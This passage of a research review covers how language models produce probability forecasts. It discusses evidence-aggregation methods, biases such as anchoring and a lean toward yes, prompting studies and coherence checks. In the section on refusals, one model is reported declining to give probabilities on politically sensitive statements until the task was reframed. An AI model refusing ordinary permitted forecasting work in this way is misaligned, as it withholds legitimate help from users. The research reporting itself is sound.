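The fourth method draws on an old idea from decision analysis, that people may judge single pieces of evidence better than they can combine them. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models. Its system first sets a prior, using historical data where a reliable series exists and otherwise a model call that includes no evidence. It then gives the model the question and one piece of evidence at a time, without ever asking for the final forecast. The model replies with labels, such as strong support for or strong opposition to an option, and identifies the source on which the evidence ultimately rests.

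A fixed table turns the labels into likelihoods. For an option that can be true or false on its own, strong support means that the evidence has an 85% chance of appearing if the option is true and 15% if it is false. That is a ratio of 5.7 to 1 (the figure in the central-bank example), which adds 1.73 to the log odds. The system keeps only one item from each group that shares a source. It can also repeat each judgment up to ten times and shrink the likelihood toward neutral if the replies disagree. The rest is arithmetic:

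log odds of the forecast = log odds of the prior + the weighted sum of the items' log likelihood ratios.

The weights depend on the kind of evidence, so a direct report of the result can count for more than background information. Because the sum is computed without calling a model, anyone can remove an item of evidence and see exactly how much the forecast changes.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt that gave the same model all the same evidence. The Brier score improved from 0.274 to 0.210 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.297 to 0.192 for Grok-4.20-Fast. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained a little, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not gain at all. A closer look at 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini shows where the improvement came from:

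| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt with LEAP's prior, average of two draws | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without its prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated judgments | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Without a base rate to start from, LEAP did worse than the single prompt. Giving the single prompt the same prior and about the same computing budget closed less than a third of its gap with LEAP, so judging the evidence separately seems to help. Grouping the evidence by source mattered because, as the central-bank example suggests, counting the same survey twice makes a forecast too extreme.

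These results are promising, but they are weaker evidence about forecasting than the headline scores suggest. Only 157 of the benchmark's 347 tasks concern future events. The others are research puzzles with known answers, which the researchers rewrote, mostly as multiple-choice questions. The method also assumes that the remaining items are independent given the outcome. But two articles with different sources can reflect the same rumor, and one article can change the meaning of another, which a model can't detect if it sees them one at a time.

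### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Psychologists have found that the wording of a question affects the probabilities people give. In a 1995 study by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, about 16% of answers to problems such as interpreting a medical test followed Bayes' rule when the problems used percentages, and about 46% did when they used counts such as "10 out of every 1,000 women". It is unclear whether counts help models in the same way. *BASIL* (2025) describes asking a model how many times out of n it would predict that something is true, but this asks about the model's own answers, not about how often an event happens. The equivalent of the human experiment would be to ask in how many of 100 similar situations the bank cuts its rate.

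Splitting an event into parts also changes people's answers. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994, arguing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more reasons to mind. One group of their subjects put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and its estimates added up to 73%.

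The evidence for a similar effect in models is indirect. When Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for four possible answers to science questions instead of one, with a probability for each, the calibration error of its top answer fell from 0.234 to 0.065. Listing alternatives apparently lowered the model's confidence in its top answer, much as it does for people. Prophet Arena, the live benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), splits questions such as who will win the basketball championship into a yes-or-no question for each team. Support theory would predict that the probabilities for all the teams add up to more than 100%. Models are known to give inconsistent answers to related questions, but that alone does not show that they have this particular bias.

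Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number that someone has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 experiment, a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and people then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Models move toward numbers in their prompts. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 make forecasts, then showed them the human crowd's median. Both models became more accurate, and they moved more when their first forecast was further from the median (a correlation of almost 0.9).

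A crowd's forecast is good evidence, so it was sensible for the models to move toward it. They moved too little or too unevenly, and a plain average of their first forecast and the crowd's would have scored better. A test of anchoring needs an uninformative number. The prompt in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) may contain one by accident, because it illustrates the required format with a probability of 0.73. Running the same questions with 0.27 as the example would show whether the example affects the forecasts.

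People disagree about what probability words like "unlikely" mean, which is one reason forecasters prefer numbers. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models rank these words in roughly the same order as people do but assign higher numbers to both positive and negative expressions. A system that asks a model for words and converts them to numbers using a table based on human readers could therefore err consistently in one direction. Developers can avoid this by fitting the table to the model's past answers, as Tian and colleagues did in one version of their method.

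### Round numbers

Models tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in answers to exam questions and mathematics problems on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were right. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found a similar pattern in percentages that weren't probabilities. Between 89% and 100% of the percentages in models' investment advice were multiples of five when the models had no web search.

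In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found that rounding human forecasts consistently made them less accurate. They took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and rounded them to the few steps that verbal expressions allow, including the seven that US intelligence analysts use. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss is small in absolute terms. For a calibrated forecaster, rounding adds the square of the rounding error to the expected Brier score. If the forecasts are spread evenly over the scale, rounding to the nearest 5% adds about 0.0002, and rounding to seven equal steps adds about 0.0017.

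This suggests that rounding to multiples of five is not the models' main problem. Giving the same 95 to easy and hard questions loses far more information than rounding 93 to 95. Dai and Wang found that models separated their right answers from their wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, even though the shorter scale has only 21 steps. A scale from 0 to 5 was worse than either. It is uncertain how far these results apply to forecasts, because models have more reason to repeat high values on exam questions they mostly get right than on questions about the future.

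### The bias toward yes

Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, a habit called acquiescence. Schoenegger and colleagues reported something similar in twelve models. The models' 1,007 forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved as yes. With so few questions, the twelve-point gap could be partly luck. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found evidence of the same tendency in a larger sample, putting 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models and measuring the signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome.

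| Model | Mean signed error | Brier score | Brier score without the constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | +0.071 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| GPT-4o | +0.118 | 0.183 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.140 | 0.182 | 0.162 |

The last column shows each score minus the square of the mean error, which is exactly how much shifting every forecast down by the mean error would lower the score (ignoring the limits at 0% and 100%). All three would still have been far behind the Metaculus community's 0.084, so the bias contributes to the gap but is not the main reason for it.

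The bias may not come from acquiescence, either. If only 35% of a set of questions resolve as yes, a forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% has a mean signed error of +0.15 without any tendency to agree. Forecasting questions often ask whether something new will happen by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. Asking each question in reverse as well would help separate the two explanations. A tendency to agree would also raise the forecast for "the bank will not cut", so the two forecasts would add up to more than 100%, whereas ignorance would leave both at 50%. The average of 57% in the older study does suggest something beyond ignorance. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so the size of the bias needs to be measured again in current ones.

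### Refusals and unusable answers

Models sometimes give no usable probability. Douven asked 15 models about 208 statements from a prediction market and at first could not extract a probability from 88% of Gemini Flash's replies and 66% of Gemini Pro's, mainly because of their formatting. Llama 3.1 8B refused to give a probability for 22.6% of the statements, objecting to politically sensitive ones. Asking again for the right format, or explaining that the task was an academic exercise, recovered nearly all the missing answers, leaving only 12 of 3,120 missing.

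How researchers handle the remaining missing or unusable forecasts can affect the results. Schoenegger and colleagues left out missing forecasts, and counted a bare "yes" as 99% and a bare "no" as 1%. Leaving out refusals makes a model that declines hard questions look more accurate than it is. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, instead replaces an unusable report with equal probabilities for all the outcomes. On binary questions, a model that scores 0.15 when it answers but fails on a tenth of the questions would then score 0.16. Many competing systems differ by no more than that.

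### Whether any of these numbers is a belief

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster has a belief to report. A model may have no such belief, and the percentage it gives might be text unconnected to anything else it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a test that needs no access to the model's inner workings. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, and in a separate conversation ask it to choose what to do. If the stated probability is the belief behind the choice, the choices should shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises, and they should contain no information about who is ill beyond what the stated probability provides.

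Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease and then decides which ones to treat. If the treated patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the decisions used information that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in diagnostic tasks from four medical settings, though they were small for the strongest models. Rounding could explain some of them, since a model that writes 30% for patients at both 28% and 32% can still treat only the second group. The absence of discrepancies would show only that a model behaves like an agent that has beliefs, not that it has beliefs in the full human sense.

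By this standard, the stated probability is the best candidate for the model's belief, at least in strong models, because there is evidence that it correlates with what they do. The token probability is a weaker candidate, since Kim and Kang moved it from 0.15 to 0.73 by changing the preceding text, without giving the model any new facts about the answer. The share of draws reflects how inclined the model is to answer yes, which can stay near zero while the model consistently treats an event as a serious possibility. LEAP's posterior is not the model's belief, because the model supplies only the labels and never sees the result. It could count as a belief of the whole system if the system then acted on it.

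## Superforecasters' methods given to models as instructions

Prompts can include instructions on how to think about a question as well as what kind of number to give. The main lessons of the Good Judgment Project's training fit in a paragraph, so developers have tried putting them into prompts. Most of these instructions have helped little, and a few have made forecasts worse.

### What the training taught people

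In its first year, the project asked volunteers whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. The training taught them to begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Italy had gone through about 60 governments in 65 years, so the base rate, meaning how often a government fell within any four months, was a bit more than one in four. Berlusconi's earlier governments had lasted longer on average, so using them as the reference class gives a lower figure. A careful forecaster looks at both.

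The forecaster then adjusts for news in proportion to how much each item reveals, usually in small steps. In the fall of 2011, Italy's rising borrowing costs and Berlusconi's shrinking majority were both reasons to raise the probability that he would leave office, and he resigned in November. The training also taught forecasters to avoid overconfidence and to avoid noticing only the evidence that supports their view. A standard remedy, known as "consider the opposite," is to list reasons why the expected outcome might not happen.

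In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to this probability training, to a module on imagining alternative scenarios, or to no training. Each module took about 45 minutes and included questions to check understanding. Both modules helped, but probability training helped more. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for how early people forecast and how often they updated.

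| Brier score of forecasts made in | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, no training | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Year 1, alone, probability training | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Year 2, alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Year 2, alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Year 2, in teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Year 2, in teams, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
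| Year 2, superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

(The table halves the figures from Mellers and colleagues because they use the doubled version of the Brier score.) Training improved the scores of people working alone by 6% to 10% in every period. In the second-year teams it helped only in the middle weeks, perhaps because teammates were already correcting each other's mistakes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covered all four years of the experiment and found that trained forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones.

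The evidence for frequent updating is weaker. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists it among the behaviors that predict accuracy, but people chose how often to update. Those who updated often may have been more accurate because they followed the news closely.

### Bias, information and noise

In 2021, Ville Satopää and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, proposed a statistical model that divides forecasters' errors into bias, lack of information, and noise. A forecaster who sets every probability ten points too high is biased. One who hasn't heard that parliament has scheduled a confidence vote lacks information. One who says 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday without learning anything in between makes noisy forecasts.

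In the model, many small influences add up to a number Z, and an event happens if Z is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of Z and turns it into a probability. Information is the covariance between the reading and Z, noise is the variation in the reading that is unrelated to Z, and bias is a constant shift up or down. Researchers can fit the model to two groups' forecasts on the same questions to estimate how much bias, information and noise each contribute to the difference between the groups' Brier scores.

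Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the project's data and found that noise reduction contributed consistently to the gains from training, teamwork and selecting superforecasters. Noise reduction accounted for the largest part of the gain from training, although the designers had mostly meant the training to correct biases. This matters for language models because averaging several runs, as most forecasting systems already do, also reduces noise.

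### The 38-prompt study

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, ran the broadest test of such instructions on models in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). They gave 100 binary questions from ForecastBench to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, at least four months after each model's training cutoff. The control prompt asked only for a probability. Each of the other 37 prompts added or changed one thing, such as an instruction to start from a base rate. Each model answered each question once per prompt, with random sampling turned off.

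The models also had no access to news or a search tool. Under these conditions, some questions were nearly unanswerable, such as whether an airport in central France would be warmer on December 15 than on December 8. The four models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not far below the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

The preregistered main analysis used a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences among questions and among models. A simpler preregistered analysis treated all the forecasts as independent. The table shows how much some of the instructions changed the Brier score compared with the control prompt.

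| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| State a general principle before forecasting | −0.011 | −0.015* |
| Imagine each outcome has happened and explain how | −0.008 | −0.013 |
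| Weigh several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Act as a highly accurate superforecaster | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Set a prior and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030* | +0.025* |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033* | +0.028* |

(Negative numbers are improvements. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after a correction for testing 37 prompts at once.)

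In the main analysis, no prompt significantly improved the forecasts, and two clearly made them worse. The simpler analysis found three prompts that helped, but it overstates the evidence because four models answering the same question tend to err in the same direction.

The main analysis also looks more negative than it should, because the published p-values seem to have been corrected twice. For the prompt about 100 similar cases, the reported test statistic of −2.56 corresponds to a p-value of 0.010 before correction and 0.13 after it. The paper lists 0.13 as the uncorrected value and 0.77 as the corrected one. The prompt's effect is not significant either way, but 0.13 is much closer to the threshold than 0.77.

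An improvement of 0.011 to 0.014 is roughly 5% or 6% of these models' average score, close to the low end of what training achieved for people. The best few of 37 results are bound to be due partly to luck, so the true effects are probably smaller. Still, the study was too small to rule out that asking a model for base rates helps about as much as teaching people to use base rates.

Part of any gain may come from a lower average forecast, which would reduce a bias toward yes. Forecasts averaged 45.3% with the control prompt and 42.7% with the prompt about 100 similar cases. If, say, 35% of the questions resolved as yes, this shift alone would improve the Brier score by 0.103² − 0.077² = 0.005, about a third of the measured effect.

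### Why the Bayesian prompt did harm

The Bayesian reasoning prompt instructed the model to choose a prior, update it for each new piece of information and report the result. Forecasts made with this prompt were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control prompt. Moving forecasts further from 50% improves accuracy only if it is done on the right questions. The standard deviation of the forecasts rose from 0.185 to 0.250, which increased their variance by 0.028. If the added spread were unrelated to the outcomes, it would worsen the Brier score by the same amount, and the score worsened by between 0.025 and 0.030. In the terms of Satopää and colleagues, the instruction added noise and almost no information.

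Step-by-step reasoning also spread the forecasts out, increasing the variance by 0.015, but the score improved, so at least some of the added spread was justified. The difference is probably that a model without search has no new information to update on. If the prompt asks for a series of updates anyway, the model can only list things it already took into account and count them again.

Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study on the same questions, adding OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. They combined the more promising instructions, generated prompts with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and borrowed prompts from earlier forecasting research. Again, none of the prompts helped significantly. A prompt containing all the promising methods from research on people changed the score by −0.009. Combining base rates with the 100 similar cases changed it by −0.004, and combining base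 rates with step-by-step reasoning changed it by 0.000. The combinations should have done better if the first study's two best instructions had each had a real effect.

One prompt, written by superforecasters, made forecasts significantly worse in the main analysis (+0.023). It instructs the model to give the odds of the event, then two or three other statements that would make the event more or less likely if true, then new odds given each statement, and finally an overall judgment. It doesn't instruct the model to estimate how likely the other statements are, which a forecaster needs to know to combine the conditional odds correctly.

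### Personas

Many systems tell the model that it is a superforecaster. A short version of this instruction changed the score by −0.001 in the first study, and a longer version changed it by −0.002 in the second. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models forecast less accurately when the prompt had them tell a fictional story about the event, even with the same news articles.

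Some developers instead run a model several times with different personalities and combine the results. Metaculus tried this informally in one bot and in an unpublished experiment on 30 questions, and saw little or no improvement. In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, one developer describes starting with 13 named roles, including a proponent, an opponent and various specialists, and later replacing them with a fixed weighted average of two models, which was cheaper and about as accurate. These anecdotal results agree with the controlled ones.

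### Searching for a better prompt automatically

GPT-4o and other models of its generation are now old, and a person can write only a limited number of prompts. In June 2025, Metaculus published an experiment in which a program searched for effective prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 25 prompts, the program tested them on 112 open questions, and Gemini then altered and combined the best five to make the next batch. After 100 prompts, the program tested the best ones on 230 other questions. All the models received recent news. The baseline was the standard prompt for Metaculus's bots, which already includes some advice from human forecasting.

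The questions had not yet resolved, so the program treated the Metaculus community's forecast as the true probability. On this version of the baseline score, the community's own forecasts would earn 38.8, the maximum, and always answering 50% would earn 0. The small model GPT-4.1-nano rose from −6.4 with the standard prompt to 11.7 with the better of two optimized prompts. GPT-4.1 rose from 15.0 to 21.5. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 20.3 to 18.1 at best. The prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 also helped o4-mini but hurt Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, so they were not good general advice on forecasting.

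The gain for GPT-4.1 didn't carry over to a live tournament. In fall 2025, according to Metaculus, the bot with the optimized prompt beat its rivals by an average of 2.76 points per question, while the same model with the standard prompt beat them by 4.71. The search had judged prompts by their agreement with the community, which is a different goal from accuracy. It had also used a single run per question, whereas the live bots combine several. A prompt that only makes each run more consistent would score well in the search but lose most of its advantage in the tournament.

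The optimized bot did better the following season, in spring 2026, when it came seventh among Metaculus's own 65 bots. Metaculus gives its average as 6.84, just ahead of GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning at 6.47, but the margins of error overlap widely. In both experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their title tended to do badly, as in the 38-prompt study.

### What bot makers report

Surveys of tournament entrants cover newer models and complete systems, but they show only which habits correlate with success. In the fall 2025 survey, Metaculus found that among prize winners, bots that rigorously calculated base rates scored higher (a correlation of 0.38). About 40% of the top 15 did so, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* reports a correlation of only 0.02 for the next season, spring 2026, and slightly negative correlations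 for scenario analysis and for having a model criticize its own forecast. None of the 33 features in that survey was significant after correction. With only 41 bots, the true correlation for base rates could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.3, so the survey doesn't show that base rates are useless.

The survey answer also covers very different practices. One developer told Metaculus that the most useful change was to have code look up a base rate before the model saw any news, and then to limit how far the model could move from it. That system takes the base rate from data, whereas a model that has only been told to think about base rates may make one up. Another developer said that the benefit of working on prompts was shrinking quickly as models improved.

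### Keeping a running record of beliefs

Superforecasters write down an estimate, look for evidence, revise the estimate and repeat. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) built this routine into a program that uses a language model. The model can search up to about ten times per question. At each step it fills in a form with its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. At the next step it receives the form along with the new search results.

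Murphy tested the form on 400 past ForecastBench questions by removing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Both versions averaged five runs and, on market questions, showed the model the current market price. The table uses the Brier Index, where higher scores are better.

| Model | Index without the form | Gain on market questions | Gain overall | Spread between runs, market questions |
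|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +5.3 | +3.0 | 0.094 → 0.030 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +4.1 | +2.0 | 0.105 → 0.032 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | rose slightly |

The form improved both Gemini models' forecasts, almost entirely on market questions, but had no effect on GPT-5.4's. Without the form, all three models did worse on market questions than the market price they had been shown, which scored 81.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2 with the form. The form may have kept the Gemini models from moving away from a good starting estimate as search results accumulated. In a smaller test of 100 questions, deleting older search results and keeping only the latest form and the most recent results did no measurable harm and may have helped.

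Part of the Gemini models' gain may have come from submitting a forecast more often when they had the form. Without it, another model, Kimi K2.5, submitted a forecast in only 6.2% of its runs on market questions, and every failed run counted as a forecast of 50%. Murphy left out Kimi K2.5's results for this reason, but the Gemini models may sometimes have failed in the same way.

### Why the advice transfers so weakly

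One explanation is that models have already learned the advice from books and articles about superforecasting in their training text, and may apply it without being told to. This would fit the prompt search, where the weakest model gained most and the reasoning model gained nothing. It fits less well with the first 38-prompt study, in which the control prompt asked for a number with no reasoning. If the models had learned useful methods but weren't applying them, asking for step-by-step reasoning should have helped more than it did, although these models had no news to apply the methods to.

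Another explanation is that the instructions reduce noise, as training did in people, and so have little left to improve in a system that already averages several runs. The 38-prompt study can't test this well because it used single answers with sampling turned off. Repeated runs would have given nearly the same forecast, though rewording the question might still have changed it.

Murphy's experiment is more informative, and it suggests that steadier runs were only a small part of the benefit. Random variation adds its variance to the expected Brier score, and averaging five runs divides that variance by five. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on market questions, the reduction in spread should have improved the score by about (0.094² − 0.030²)/5 = 0.0016. The measured gain corresponds to about 0.020, so less noise would explain about 8% of it. That share could be larger if a few questions had most of the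 spread, but no more than about half, so the form must also have improved the average forecast.

The third possibility is that naming a method doesn't make a model carry it out. A model can use the words "prior" and "posterior" correctly and still guess both numbers. The harm from Bayesian prompts supports this explanation, as do the gains from Murphy's form, which makes the model revise an actual estimate. LEAP's success with likelihoods also supports it, because a program did the arithmetic. But Murphy also tried an explicit Bayesian calculation from the model's own likelihoods and found it less accurate than letting the model revise its estimate informally. Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the likelihoods are poor or the evidence overlaps. Supplying historical frequencies didn't noticeably improve Murphy's system either, because its searches found better data.

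An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model the same news under three conditions: the standard prompt, that prompt with an instruction to use a base rate, and that prompt with a base rate calculated from data by a program. Each condition would need both a single run and an average of twenty runs per question. If the instruction improves single runs but not the averages, its benefit was noise reduction. If only the calculated base rate helps, the model was failing to carry out the instruction. If neither helps and the model's reasoning under the standard prompt already includes suitable base rates, the instruction was probably redundant. Based on the precision of the 38-prompt study, the experiment would need at least 200 questions, each answered by four models, to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.011.

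## Whether forecasts on related questions fit together

A prompt tries to improve one forecast at a time. Another way to find errors is to compare a model's forecasts on related questions, because some combinations cannot all be right. Three constraints cover most cases:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.
- If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, such as a central bank cutting, holding or raising its rate, their probabilities add up to 1.
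- A narrower event is no likelier than a broader one that includes it. A candidate can't be more likely to win by five points or more than by one point or more.

Forecasts are coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes could produce every forecast. Anyone can check this without waiting for the questions to resolve.

### Correcting an incoherent pair

Suppose that in two separate conversations a model gives a 70% chance of a rate cut in March and a 45% chance of no cut, for a total of 115%. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that such forecasts have two defects, which *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) sets out. First, a bettor can exploit them with a set of bets known as a Dutch book. Someone who sold a ticket paying $1 on each outcome, at prices of 70 cents and 45 cents, would collect $1.15 and pay out $1 whatever the bank did. Second,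 some coherent pair of forecasts, which would add up to 100%, has a better total Brier score whether or not the bank cuts rates.

Subtracting half of the excess from each forecast gives 62.5% and 37.5%, the nearest coherent pair. This correction is called projection. The table shows the squared errors before and after it.

| | Bank cuts | Bank does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| "Cut" (70% → 62.5%) | 0.090 → 0.141 | 0.490 → 0.391 |
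| "No cut" (45% → 37.5%) | 0.203 → 0.141 | 0.303 → 0.391 |
| Total | 0.293 → 0.281 | 0.793 → 0.781 |

The total falls by 0.011 whichever outcome occurs. If each pair of forecasts is plotted as a point, the coherent pairs lie on a straight line through the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The adjustment moves the original point to the line by the shortest path, which meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to either outcome shrinks by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.075² + 0.075² ≈ 0.011.

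Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that, under every continuous proper scoring rule, any incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent replacement that scores better whatever happens, and no coherent set has such a replacement. The replacement depends on the rule. For the log score, averaging the log odds of 70% and 55% (the chance of a cut implied by the second answer) gives 62.8%.

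The guarantee covers only the total loss. If the bank cuts, projection raises the loss on the first question from 0.090 to 0.141. Projection lowers the expected loss on that question only if the true probability of a cut is below 66.25%, halfway between the old forecast and the new one.

This is why researchers disagree about whether projection helps. Studies of people usually score all the related judgments together, so projection is certain to improve the total squared error. A developer usually cares about one question and adds the others only as a check, and projection can make the forecast on that question worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate with a forecast 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Projection sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50%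 and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it wrong, although the expected total loss still falls.

### Incoherence as a sign of poor judgment

Incoherence can also help decide whose forecasts deserve more weight. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) presents a method for combining forecasts from experts who contradict themselves or skip questions. According to Collins, Mandel and colleagues in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023), weighting forecasters by coherence in the 2008 paper improved group forecasts about sports and the economy.

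The usual procedure measures the distance d from a person's answers to the nearest coherent set and gives less weight to people whose answers are farther from it. One common weight is e^(−βd), where β sets how severe the penalty is. For the pair of 70% and 45%, d is 0.106. With β = 10, a forecaster who gave those answers would get about 35% of the weight of a perfectly coherent one.

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, corrected and weighted people's answers, and improved on a plain average by up to 30%. In their experiments, 58 students judged statements on 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that weighting alone reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4%.

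Weighting worked best when the related statements were far apart. Students who saw them together could make the numbers add up without knowing the answer. With dozens of other statements in between, the students who stayed coherent were mostly those who knew who had walked on the moon first. A student's coherence on the other topics was a much weaker guide to accuracy. Incoherence therefore seems to be more a sign that someone doesn't know a particular answer than a sign of poor judgment in general.

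In a second task, participants had to apply Bayes' theorem to statistics about two species of turtle. Weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 38.0%, because the same reasoning produces both coherent and correct answers. However, four participants answered 50% to every question, which was coherent but uninformative, and very severe weighting in large groups sometimes gave them most of the influence. Karvetski and colleagues had already encountered this problem and got better results by leaving the negation constraint out of their weights.

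Professional analysts' forecasts also benefit from corrections. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts base rates and twelve clues and asked which of four tribes a detained person belonged to. The largest reported gain, a 61% reduction in error, came from making each analyst's probabilities add up to 100% and then combining the analysts' answers. The correction doesn't account for the whole reduction, because combining judgments improves accuracy even when each person's probabilities are already coherent.

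A model that gets each question in a separate conversation has no access to its other answers, so it resembles the students whose statements were widely spaced. Asking the questions together removes the contradictions, so they can no longer serve as a signal. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b about 14 overlapping events, such as a stock's next daily return falling within a given range. Asking about all 14 in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence.

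### Consistency checks on models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether coherent models are also accurate. They took questions from prediction platforms and news articles, had a model write logically related questions, and put each question separately to eight models, with and without an instruction to reason first. They measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee against the forecasts. Giving an event a 70% chance of happening and a 45% chance of not happening scores 0.024 on their scale, and a score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this negation check more than half the time.

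The table shows how strongly incoherence on some of the ten checks correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The second column shows whether a forecaster who always says 50% would pass each check.

| Check | Always 50% passes? | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
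| A reworded question gets the same forecast | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A narrower event is no likelier than a broader one | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| All ten checks combined | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster fails by always answering 50% had the highest correlations with Brier scores of all ten. The pattern on the platform questions is less clear. It makes sense that checks are more informative when a forecaster can't pass them by hedging, but general ability explains part of the correlation. The models' error rate on a standard exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks combined.

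Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by generating related questions and adjusting the forecasts to fit together. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably so on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship among 15 newer models. Ranking the models by the bettor's guaranteed profit gave a similar order to ranking them by Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.91), although the profit varied about a hundredfold and the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. This result came from a single kind of question, about daily stock returns.

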